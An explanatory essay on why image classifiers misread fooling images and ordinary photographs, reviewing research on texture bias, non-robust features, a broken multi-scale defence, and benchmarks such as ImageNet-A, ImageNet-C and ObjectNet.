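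When a network misclassified a whole CIFAR-10 picture, it generally needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence in its label than when it was right, even though the networks were less confident about the pictures they got wrong. Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed, as did randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels in training and testing. Dropping pixels also raised accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures by about 5 to 6 percentage points, but lowered it by 1 to 3 points on clean ones.

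### Texture and shape

The surface of an object looks much the same in every small patch, whereas its outline usually extends across many. If networks rely on small patches, they may therefore be recognising texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made these with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another, and started only from pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each altered picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and clicked on one of 16 classes.

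Excluding answers that matched neither clue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the class. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored only 10.0% when trained and tested on these pictures, compared with 70.0% on normal ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 still scored 79.0%. It now classified the contradictory pictures by shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture was not built into the network's design. It also handled almost every kind of distortion they tried better than before, except blur.

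In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the test itself. Style transfer copies more than texture, such as colours and pieces of outline. It also spreads the elephant's skin over the background as well as the cat, so the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does. The buttons people clicked showed the classes as silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

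Their main point is that such a test measures which clue a network prefers rather than how much it depends on that clue. A network may follow texture when the clues conflict because there is more of it, and still do well without it. To measure dependence, they damaged one kind of information at a time and left the others as intact as possible. They cut photographs into 9 or 36 tiles and shuffled them, smoothed away fine texture with a filter that keeps edges, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 classes. The table gives accuracy on the damaged pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals, for people and some of the networks.

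| | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

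The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture and almost three-quarters when the 36 tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape (the form of an object's parts) rather than texture.

However, shuffling was the stronger treatment. By the researchers' measures, at nearly the same settings, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the shape. This may explain part of the difference between a loss of a fifth and a loss of three-quarters. Shuffling also creates hard edges between tiles, which no training picture contained. In other tests, which damaged two kinds of information together, networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. These results support the researchers' conclusion without comparing single treatments.

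The size of the tiles helps reconcile these results with those from the BagNets. When a 224-pixel picture is cut into 36 tiles, each is about 37 pixels wide, and only about 3% of possible 33-pixel patches fall entirely inside one tile. With nine tiles, about 44% do. A network that added up evidence from patches of this size should therefore tolerate the nine-tile shuffle and fail on the 36-tile one, which is roughly what the basic ResNet-50 did. If it had relied on 9-pixel patches, about two-thirds of them would have stayed intact even in the 36-tile shuffle.

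Geirhos and colleagues' measurement is still valid despite this challenge. When shape and texture conflicted in their pictures, networks mostly classified them by texture and people by shape. But the broader claim that convolutional networks are inherently texture-based does not hold, and their own retraining results were already evidence against it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that older networks with basic training depend heavily on pieces of an image a few dozen pixels wide, whether those pieces contain a surface pattern or part of an outline.

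#### Transformers and vision-language models

The newer networks in the table depend less on these pieces. CLIP kept almost the same share of its accuracy as people did under every treatment. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages humanlike vision, though CLIP's different training photographs could also have contributed. The ViT did about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training, so the gain does not require a transformer. Some convolutional networks remained far more sensitive to the fine shuffle, including EfficientNet at 24.0%.

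More humanlike networks do not appear harder to fool, although they should be if dependence on small pieces caused fooling images. Freiberger and colleagues fooled CLIP with unrecognisable pictures, and Gupta and colleagues found the transformer ViT-B/16 easier to fool with static than ResNet-50. This is some evidence against the small-region account, though the comparison covers only a few networks, which may have been trained differently.

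Current vision-language models may also still rely more on fine detail than on larger shapes when the two conflict. Scenes with hidden words contain this conflict, and removing fine detail helped one model read the words. This is compatible with CLIP's good results, because a model can do well without texture and still rely on it when texture and shape disagree.

### Useful features that people cannot see

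The studies described so far looked for parts of a picture that a person could point to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also rely on patterns that people cannot make out, and that these patterns are good evidence of an image's class.

Their definition uses two classes, numbered y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any number calculated from a picture x, scaled so that its average over all pictures is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, because the feature's sign then tends to match the class. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has altered every picture, within a fixed limit, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and an unnoticeable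 change to a picture can shift it by 0.2. The feature helps to classify unaltered photographs, but an attacker can lower the average for cats to −0.1, the original average for dogs.

To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person. For example, they slightly altered a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then changed its label to "cat". They trained a new network on these altered pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

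| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had exploited only accidental quirks in the first network's weights, a second network could not have learned anything about real cats from them. The last row shows this most clearly, because every dog in its training set might have the label "cat", and a network that learned from the visible animal would then call normal dogs cats. To classify normal photographs correctly, the network had to learn from the alterations despite the visible animals.

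This also suggests why attacks transfer. Networks that learn from similar photographs will probably pick up similar non-robust features, so a change to those features will affect all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the pictures with fixed wrong labels. Attacks on the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features by rebuilding the training pictures to contain mainly what an adversarially trained network responded to. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had considerable resistance to attacks, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the data rather than the training method.

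#### Objections

In one of the responses that Ilyas and colleagues discuss, Gabriel Goh showed that some visible features leak into the alterations. A change towards "cat" may add a trace of something people would also consider catlike. When the wrong labels are random, a network can gain a little accuracy from such traces. Leakage can't easily explain the results with fixed labels, because the visible features then favour the wrong answer.

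Preetum Nakkiran found a clearer limit by constructing alterations that fool one network but not others, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the cases without this cause "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

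A third objection concerns the word "useful", since a pattern can help sort photographs into ten given classes but be of little use for anything else. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should also be able to learn good general-purpose descriptions of pictures from them alone. It concludes that they are not real features in this sense.

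All of this work concerns perturbed photographs. The same features, pushed further, could also produce images that look like static, since a search with no limit on its changes can keep adding whatever raises the score. The transfer results from Nguyen and colleagues fit a mixture of features and bugs, because a second network often gave a patterned image the same label but rarely with the same near certainty.

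Researchers could apply the test by Ilyas and colleagues to fooling images. They would use one network to evolve a large set of images of static for each digit, train a new network only on those images, and test it on real handwriting. If the new network read the digits well above chance, the static would have to contain features that are useful for recognizing real digits, whether or not people can see them. Failure would suggest that the static mostly exploits the first network's blind spots. Nguyen and colleagues did train networks on fooling images, but they gave the images a separate label so that the networks would learn to reject them.

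### A defence that combines several scales

If a faint or local pattern can determine the label, one possible remedy is to require evidence for the class at several levels of detail. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defence that does something like this. It shrinks the picture to several sizes, adds random noise to each copy, enlarges the copies again and gives them all to the network together. Separate classifiers compute class scores from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax then rescales the scores and takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class, so that an extreme score from one layer cannot determine the result.

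Without adversarial training, the defended networks reportedly classified about 72% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 48% for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. When the researchers started from a blank picture and changed it without this limit to make a network classify it as "cat", the result had catlike features instead of looking like static.

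Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the attacks used to test the defense had been too weak. Using the published code, they measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 against a standard set of attacks. They then altered the defended network so that a successful attack was guaranteed to exist near every picture. The original attack method found one only 60% of the time. The random noise and CrossMax disrupted the gradients that the attack follows, which made the network look more secure than it was.

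Their stronger attack targeted a version of the network that used a plain average in place of CrossMax, and then transferred the altered pictures to the real one. It also averaged the gradients over many random runs and took more steps. Accuracy fell to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 pictures from each. (An earlier version of the evaluation contained a bug that allowed changes larger than the limit. These are the corrected figures.)

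Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network can be easy to attack even if changes that raise its scores look meaningful to people. The catlike pictures are still interesting for fooling images because they suggest that combining scales can make the results of an unlimited search recognisable. Fort and Whitaker later used a related method to draw whole scenes with CLIP. But a gradient search that misses nearby attacks may also miss pictures of static that would score just as well. The evolutionary search from 2014 needs no gradients, so it would be a useful check.

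### How far small regions explain fooling images

Reliance on small parts explains many of the patterned images well, including the rows of buttons labelled "remote control", because a network that adds up local evidence can give a higher score each time a part is repeated.

The explanation is much weaker for static. In the deletion experiments, the pixels that were enough to make a network nearly certain were too sparse for people to interpret, and they usually failed on a second network. They look more like the diagnostic pixels of the hidden-digit reading, combined with accidents of a particular network's weights, than like a small object hidden in the picture. Small regions also can't explain why a score that should reflect a weak resemblance becomes 99.99%. Explaining that requires the theory of how scores grow on pictures unlike the training data.

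Where the small-region account is right, it is still little reason to trust the network. A network that identifies a tench by the fingers holding it has learned that photographs of tench often include fingers, but not what a tench is. It will score well on test pictures from the same source, since those contain fingers too. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that did well in tests by responding to rulers, which dermatologists had placed in the picture when they already suspected cancer. People use small clues as well, but they can usually compare a clue with the rest of the scene. Ordinary training rewards a network for doing so only when it improves accuracy on the training pictures.

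Reliance on small regions may therefore be a form of the general weakness rather than an alternative to it. Training can reduce this reliance, as the repainted photographs and the modern version of ResNet-50 show. But the results for transformers give some reason to doubt that reducing it would also make networks less likely to misclassify static.

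## Errors on images that nobody designed to fool

A network's reliance on small regions or misleading cues matters in ordinary use only if ordinary pictures trigger it. One argument is that fooling images give no reason to expect this, because each is produced by a directed search. A camera pointed at a street will practically never produce evolved static, so a network could fail on all such pictures and still serve its users well.

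Searching for a fooling image does not change the network, so any fault the search finds was already there when training ended. Other pictures may trigger the same fault. For example, a network that classifies yellow and black stripes as a school bus might also classify a striped awning as one.

The two arguments are compatible, because one is about how often a fault causes errors and the other is about whether it exists. Even a rare fault can matter when a network processes many pictures. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces about 2.6 million a day, so a network that misread one frame in ten million would do so about every four days. A test on 50,000 photographs would almost certainly miss that fault. But if only static triggers the fault, recording more frames of ordinary scenes won't cause errors, so the useful evidence comes from pictures that real scenes and cameras produce.

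### The leopard-print sofa

A well-known example is a sofa covered in leopard print, which Khurshudov (2015) showed to an ImageNet network in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*. Such networks could tell leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart, which he could not do himself. A jaguar's coat has large rings of spots with a small spot inside, a leopard's has smaller rings, and a cheetah's has plain spots. He suspected that the networks used only the coat pattern to identify the animals.

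The network was CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. It assigned the sofa to class 290, which is "jaguar" in the standard ImageNet numbering. Khurshudov also tried the commercial service Clarifai and Wolfram's ImageIdentify, turning the sofa by 90 degrees for the latter. He reports that Microsoft's and Google's services did no better with the turned sofa. The rotation makes the trials that used it a little less ordinary, but he altered nothing else.

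Khurshudov argued that training rewarded the network for recognizing leopards by their spots. If a collection has 99 leopards and one sofa with the same pattern, a classifier that always answers "leopard" is wrong only 1% of the time. Spots are also easier to use than the shape of a jaw, because they appear in almost every photograph of a leopard, whatever its pose. Adding spotted sofas to the training set would fix this case, but people print animal patterns on many things, and he expected such anomalies to keep appearing.

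Participants in the 2015 discussion of the noisy baseball also disagreed about the leopard-print sofa. One cited it as an example of a classifier that seems to work well but breaks down in edge cases. The defender of networks replied that the classifier was not breaking down, since it did what it was trained to do with very little computation. Someone else objected that such a sofa isn't an edge case for a person.

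"Edge case" can mean a rare case or a borderline one. The sofa is rare in the training photographs, but it isn't close to the border between sofas and leopards, and no one who sees it hesitates. Calling it an edge case therefore explains the error but doesn't make the label any more useful. ImageNet has a class for couches, so the closed label set didn't cause the error.

The sofa is good evidence that a cue can cause an error on a real object, and Khurshudov predicted the error from a guess about the cue, without any search. He chose the picture because he expected it to fail, and he doesn't report how the services handled other patterned furniture, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

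### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and label it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. The detector sometimes missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. When the elephant was in some positions, the detector also stopped detecting a cup or books that the elephant did not touch, or relabelled a chair as a couch.

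To measure how common this was, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. At each position, they compared the boxes for the original objects with those from the untouched picture. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between matching boxes was below 0.5, counting missing boxes as zero.

By this measure, 20.6% of positions were affected, though much of that came from the pasted object covering others. The figure was 4.5% when the researchers kept only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections. This number deserves more weight than the elephant pictures because it averages over positions that nobody selected for their effect.

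These errors could have several causes. Pasting an object into a photograph creates sharp outlines that no training photograph contained. It can also create an unlikely scene, such as an elephant above a sofa, but that can't be the whole explanation, because copying an object to another place in its own picture also caused errors. In one case, the detector labelled the foot of a cow near a television a "remote". Detectors also delete boxes that overlap too much, so a change to one box can make another appear or vanish some distance away. This effect has no counterpart in fooling images.

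Another experiment, which is closer to the small-region account, showed that pixels outside an animal can affect the label a detector gives it. The detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". The label stayed the same when the researchers blanked everything outside the box around the cat, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked the background inside the box. When they then put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog".

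Tsotsos suggested a broader explanation in Quanta Magazine: people look again when a scene confuses them, whereas these networks pass information forward only once. The experiments with pasted objects did not test that explanation because none of the detectors could look again.

### Noise, blur and weather

Single examples can't provide an error rate, so researchers built collections of difficult pictures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which contains the ordinary ImageNet test photographs after a program has damaged them. The program applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and heavy file compression, each at five strengths.

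Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish this from an adversarial test. Their collection measures average accuracy over kinds of damage that nobody tailored to the network, while an adversarial test looks for the worst change within a small limit. For each kind of damage, they add up a network's error rates at the five strengths and divide by AlexNet's total:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of the network's five error rates) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

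AlexNet's mean over the 15 kinds is 100 by definition. The last column of the table gives the error rate on undamaged photographs, scaled the same way.

| Network | Error on undamaged photographs | Mean corruption error | Undamaged error, AlexNet = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 63 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 69 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 55 |

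ResNet-50 made just over half as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs, but about three-quarters as many on damaged ones. Its improvement over AlexNet was largest for changes in brightness, with a score of 57, and smallest for a blur like frosted glass, with a score of 89.

Even slight compression of an image file can cause errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network they had trained on noisy photographs. At the strongest noise level, it was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly, but only 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same kind of noise but were then slightly compressed. The network's label for one picture changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%, though people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.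 The result looks much like an image perturbed to fool the network, but nobody was trying to do that.

ImageNet-C may also exaggerate the problem for some uses. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the criticism that such tests assume a network has no information about the damage, even after it has processed many images damaged in the same way. A camera in fog takes many foggy pictures in a row, and a system could adjust to them.

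### Photographs chosen because a network fails on them

Unlike pictures with fog added by a program, the pictures in ImageNet-A are unaltered photographs that a network got wrong. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and filtered them with two ResNet-50 networks. They kept a picture only if both networks misclassified all ten crops of it and neither gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion between classes could appear, and chose clear pictures by hand.

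For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those. A newly trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 2.17% of the 7,500 pictures in the whole collection, while the researchers estimate that people would get about 90% right.

The 2.17% is a poor measure of how often a network misreads dragonflies. The first filtering step is a better one, because 11% of the dragonfly photographs met a strict criterion for failure. Some of those may have been mislabelled or shown an insect too small to recognise, so the share of clear photographs with egregious errors was probably lower.

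Selecting pictures that one network misread also distorts its comparison with other networks and with people. Suppose that networks A and B and a person each misread 10% of a large set of photographs. B also misreads half of the photographs that A misreads, while the person's mistakes are independent of A's. If researchers keep only the photographs that A misread, A scores 0%, B scores 50% and the person scores 90%, although all three were equally accurate on the full set. ImageNet-A favours people further because its reviewers kept only pictures in which they could recognise the object.

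Despite this bias, the results show that networks share mistakes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified only about 2% of the images correctly. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have scored close to its usual accuracy, which is around 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures of these classes. Fooling images transfer between networks less reliably.

Many of the errors seem similar to the one with the leopard-print sofa. Networks labelled hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds, associated snow with shovels, and took leafy branches as evidence for a capuchin monkey. Other errors are harder to explain this way. As an alligator swam through successive frames, the label switched between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

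Reducing the reliance on texture did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues had shifted ResNet-50 strongly towards shape by training it on repainted photographs, but this kind of training raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Pretraining on about ten times as many photographs raised it to 11.41%. Changing the network's design helped more. A large modified ResNet reached 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%. Because the pictures were selected using a ResNet-50, some of that advantage may come from the other designs making different mistakes, as network B does in the example.

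#### Objects that are not on the list

A second collection, ImageNet-O, is more like fooling images because, as with static, no label on the network's list is correct. Hendrycks and colleagues took photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes and kept those that ResNet-50 assigned to one of the classes with high confidence. One shows verdigris, the green coating on old copper.

The researchers mixed these 2,000 pictures with ordinary ones and tested whether low confidence could pick them out. On a scale where guessing scores about 16.7 and perfect detection scores 100, ResNet-50 scored 16.2 and DeiT-base 24.8. The filter guaranteed a poor score for ResNet-50, but DeiT-base, a transformer, was not far above guessing either. People can see what these photographs show, so they don't meet the definition of fooling images. But they show that a network can be highly confident when no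 available label is correct, even if the image contains no static and was not produced by optimisation.

### Ordinary objects in unusual positions

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected images without selecting the ones that networks got wrong. They asked thousands of online workers to photograph household objects at home, in a randomly assigned room, from an assigned viewpoint and in an assigned rotation. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. The objects are mostly central and unobstructed, but a chair may lie on its back on a bed.

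On the shared classes, networks from AlexNet to the best of 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the objects correctly. In a preliminary test, seven people identified about 95%, though they had the somewhat different task of saying which objects were present in the scene.

Because the conditions were random, the researchers could see which ones mattered. Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for backgrounds, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. When only the favourable conditions were included, accuracy came close to the usual ImageNet level. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on 16 ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy only to 45%, still short of that level.

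This is the best of the three collections for judging ordinary objects, because no network's mistakes determined which images it includes. It still doesn't measure the error rate in a typical home, where chairs usually stand upright. A network that fails on an upturned chair may also have seen too few chairs from below, rather than relied on a misleading cue.

### From random noise to the nearest adversarial image

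Ford and colleagues propose a more precise connection between ordinary and adversarial errors. Their argument is about perturbed images and starts with a network whose border between right and wrong answers is flat near a given photograph.

Random noise shifts every pixel a little, but only the part of the shift that points towards the border can cause an error. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each pixel value, the shift in that one direction also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate therefore reveals how far away the border is:

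distance to the nearest error = σ × z

Here z is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds as often as the network makes an error.

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the border is 0.23 away, because a value drawn from a bell curve is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean 1% of the time. The noisy pictures are much further from the original, because their distance includes the shifts in every other direction. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the typical distance is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. A shift of 0.23 straight towards the border is therefore enough to reach an error, even though random noise that moves the picture 5.54 rarely causes one.

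In three dimensions, the same noise would move the point only about 0.17, less than the distance to the border. People's intuition about distance comes from spaces with so few dimensions, which may be why perturbed images seem so strange.

A low error rate in noise also gives little protection, according to the formula. If training cut the errors in noise from one in a hundred to one in a million, z would rise only from 2.33 to 4.75. The nearest error would then be 0.48 away instead of 0.23, still more than ten times closer than a typical noisy picture. A network can therefore be almost perfect in random noise and still be easy to attack, and *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that this is possible.

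Real borders aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with attacks on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Most of the nearest errors they found were at roughly the predicted distance. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to the photograph of a panda, the network answered "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

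They also rely on a theorem that holds for a border of any shape. For a given error rate in bell-curve noise, the typical noisy picture is at most σ × z from an error. The theorem applies only to pictures that are already noisy. The result for clean photographs is an observation about the networks they tested, and a digit network was an exception. Adversarial training had made it robust to small changes without making it better at handling noise.

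Random noise and deliberate attacks can therefore produce the same errors, which supports the general-weakness account for perturbed images. The support is much weaker for evolved static, because the argument covers only images close to a correctly classified photograph, and evolved static can be far from any photograph.

### Does adversarial training help with ordinary pictures?

Defending a network against adversarial images reduces its errors on ordinary images with some kinds of damage but increases them on images with other kinds. If ordinary and adversarial errors had one cause, the defence should reduce both.

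On the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption test, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved overall performance, especially on blurred images. Training on random noise did about as well overall and slightly increased resistance to attacks. But both methods made networks much less accurate on foggy and low-contrast images. When contrast was reduced the most, accuracy was 85.7% with normal training and 55.3% with adversarial training.

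Training on noisy photographs had a similar effect on an ImageNet network. Its accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% in Gaussian noise, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at low contrast. This is probably because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. A network that has learned to ignore small differences as noise would then also ignore part of the object.

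Adversarial training helps even less on natural photographs. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained network classified 1.68% of ImageNet-A images correctly, compared with 2.17% for a normally trained one. Both scores are so low that the difference matters little, but there is no sign of a benefit.

Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet that had seemed to work only because they hid the gradients that attacks follow. None improved accuracy on images with random noise. Testing a defence on noisy images is therefore an easy way to check whether it has moved the network's decision boundary, although passing the test does not prove that the network is secure.

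### Current models

The figures from 2018 and 2019 describe networks trained on about a million photographs, and models trained on far more pictures now do much better. In *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026), a version of MetaCLIP, a relative of CLIP, scored 91.25 on ObjectNet and 95.75 on ImageNet, a gap of 4.5 points. For a version of SigLIP, another model, the gap was about 9 points. These scores measure recall, whereas Barbu and colleagues reported accuracy, and scores so close to 100 leave less room for a gap. Even so, they suggest that the 40-point loss of 2019 is not a permanent property of neural networks.

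Models still lose a lot of accuracy on harder tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the standard puzzles and 80.6% of those from outside the standard range. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. The models had no special training on either set, so the second set may just be harder. Failing to fold a shape correctly also has no obvious connection with static.

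Detectors still miss things in plain view. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) repeats something like the elephant experiment with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes. The researchers used an image generator to insert objects into street scenes. Detection depended more on an object's position than on what the object was, and the detector could miss a robot in one area of the road but find it in another. Missing an object on a road is closer to a real hazard than missing an elephant in a living room, though the objects were still artificial.

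*DASH* (2025) gives examples without inserted objects. A detector that the researchers used to check their results missed clearly visible pots and taps, plush mice and coloured eggs. The missed mice and eggs suggest that it had learned what mice and eggs usually look like rather than everything people call by those names. The examples come from a review of the detector's failures, so they don't show how often it failed.

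#### When the model may answer freely

Conversational models can answer that a picture shows nothing, so a closed set of labels can't explain their errors. They don't always give that answer, even when there is no picture. *Mirage Probes* discusses confident answers that models gave without one. Nobody had to search for a fooling image to produce this failure, and it can't be explained by a patch of pixels.

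As in the hidden-digit reading, the question may assume that an object is present, as "What breed is the dog?" assumes a dog. A fair test would give models noise, a blank page and no picture, each once with "What, if anything, do you see?" and once with a question that assumes an object. If the errors occurred only with the second question, the wording would be the cause. If a model also named objects in noise when asked the open question, its failure would be much closer to that of the 2014 networks. Correct answers without a picture would not count in the model's favour, since it would be guessing from the question.

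### Accidents and attacks

The risk from accidental errors depends on how often ordinary conditions trigger them and how much harm they do. The argument that fooling images almost never arise by chance is therefore sound for accidents, but it doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker needs only one picture that works and can search for it. Ford and colleagues add that errors on pictures with random noise already show that a system is insecure, since an attacker could try noisy pictures until one succeeded.

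Many deliberate evasions don't require a search through pixels either. The profile photos with hidden text that Peng and colleagues collected were attacks on a deployed content-checking system. They exploited its failure to recognize large shapes rather than any tendency to detect objects in static.

Tests of commercial services are closer to real use than laboratory experiments are, though they don't record real accidents. The services that mislabelled the sofa are one example. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention earlier work in which impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over a picture, made Google's Cloud Vision service fail. Rosenfeld and colleagues uploaded a photograph of a sign to Google's service after pasting in a keyboard well away from the sign. The service read "dog bi" with the keyboard in one place and "La Cop" with it in another.

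These trials found the faults in products people could use, but the researchers chose the pictures, and the trials do not show that anyone was harmed. To blame a crash or a wrong diagnosis on the weakness that fooling images exploit, an investigator would need the original picture and access to the network. The investigator could then test whether covering the suspected cue corrects the answer and whether adding the cue to other pictures reproduces the mistake.

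### Which ordinary errors share a cause with fooling images

*Facial Attributes* (2018) defines a "natural adversarial image" as a misclassified photograph that an imperceptible change would correct. This is a poor test of whether the error shares a cause with deliberately made fooling images, because a small change can push a network without special training to almost any answer, including the right one. Many ordinary mistakes would therefore meet the definition, whatever caused them.

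In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) improved the comparison of errors by using an artificial visual task in which they knew the true border between classes and could generate practically unlimited training pictures. Ordinary errors clustered near that border, on pictures that tended to be hard for people too. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious. When the researchers allowed only changes that led to pictures the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared.

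This is the best support for the view that adversarial images predict little about ordinary use, but it depends on the training pictures covering the task almost completely. ImageNet does not cover the world that well. An ordinary photo of a leopard-print sofa falls into one of its gaps, and a network can make a mistake on it that people find inexcusable, even when no attacker is involved.

Confident labels for things outside the list, such as the pictures in ImageNet-O, are therefore the ordinary errors most like fooling images. In both cases, no label is correct and the network has had no training that would lower its confidence. The next most similar errors come from a cue that appears without its usual object. The spots on the sofa and the feeder without a hummingbird correspond to the buttons and stripes in the patterned images, though not to the static.

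Slight noise and compression cause errors when a photograph lies close to the border between two classes, as perturbed images do. Errors on images with fog, low contrast or upturned chairs mostly have other causes. Fog and low contrast hide information, and an upturned chair appears in a position that was rare in training. Adversarial training makes networks less accurate in fog, which suggests that one remedy will not fix all these errors. Even if nobody could evolve another fooling image, networks would still confuse classes that people also find hard to tell apart, and detectors would still delete boxes because they overlap.
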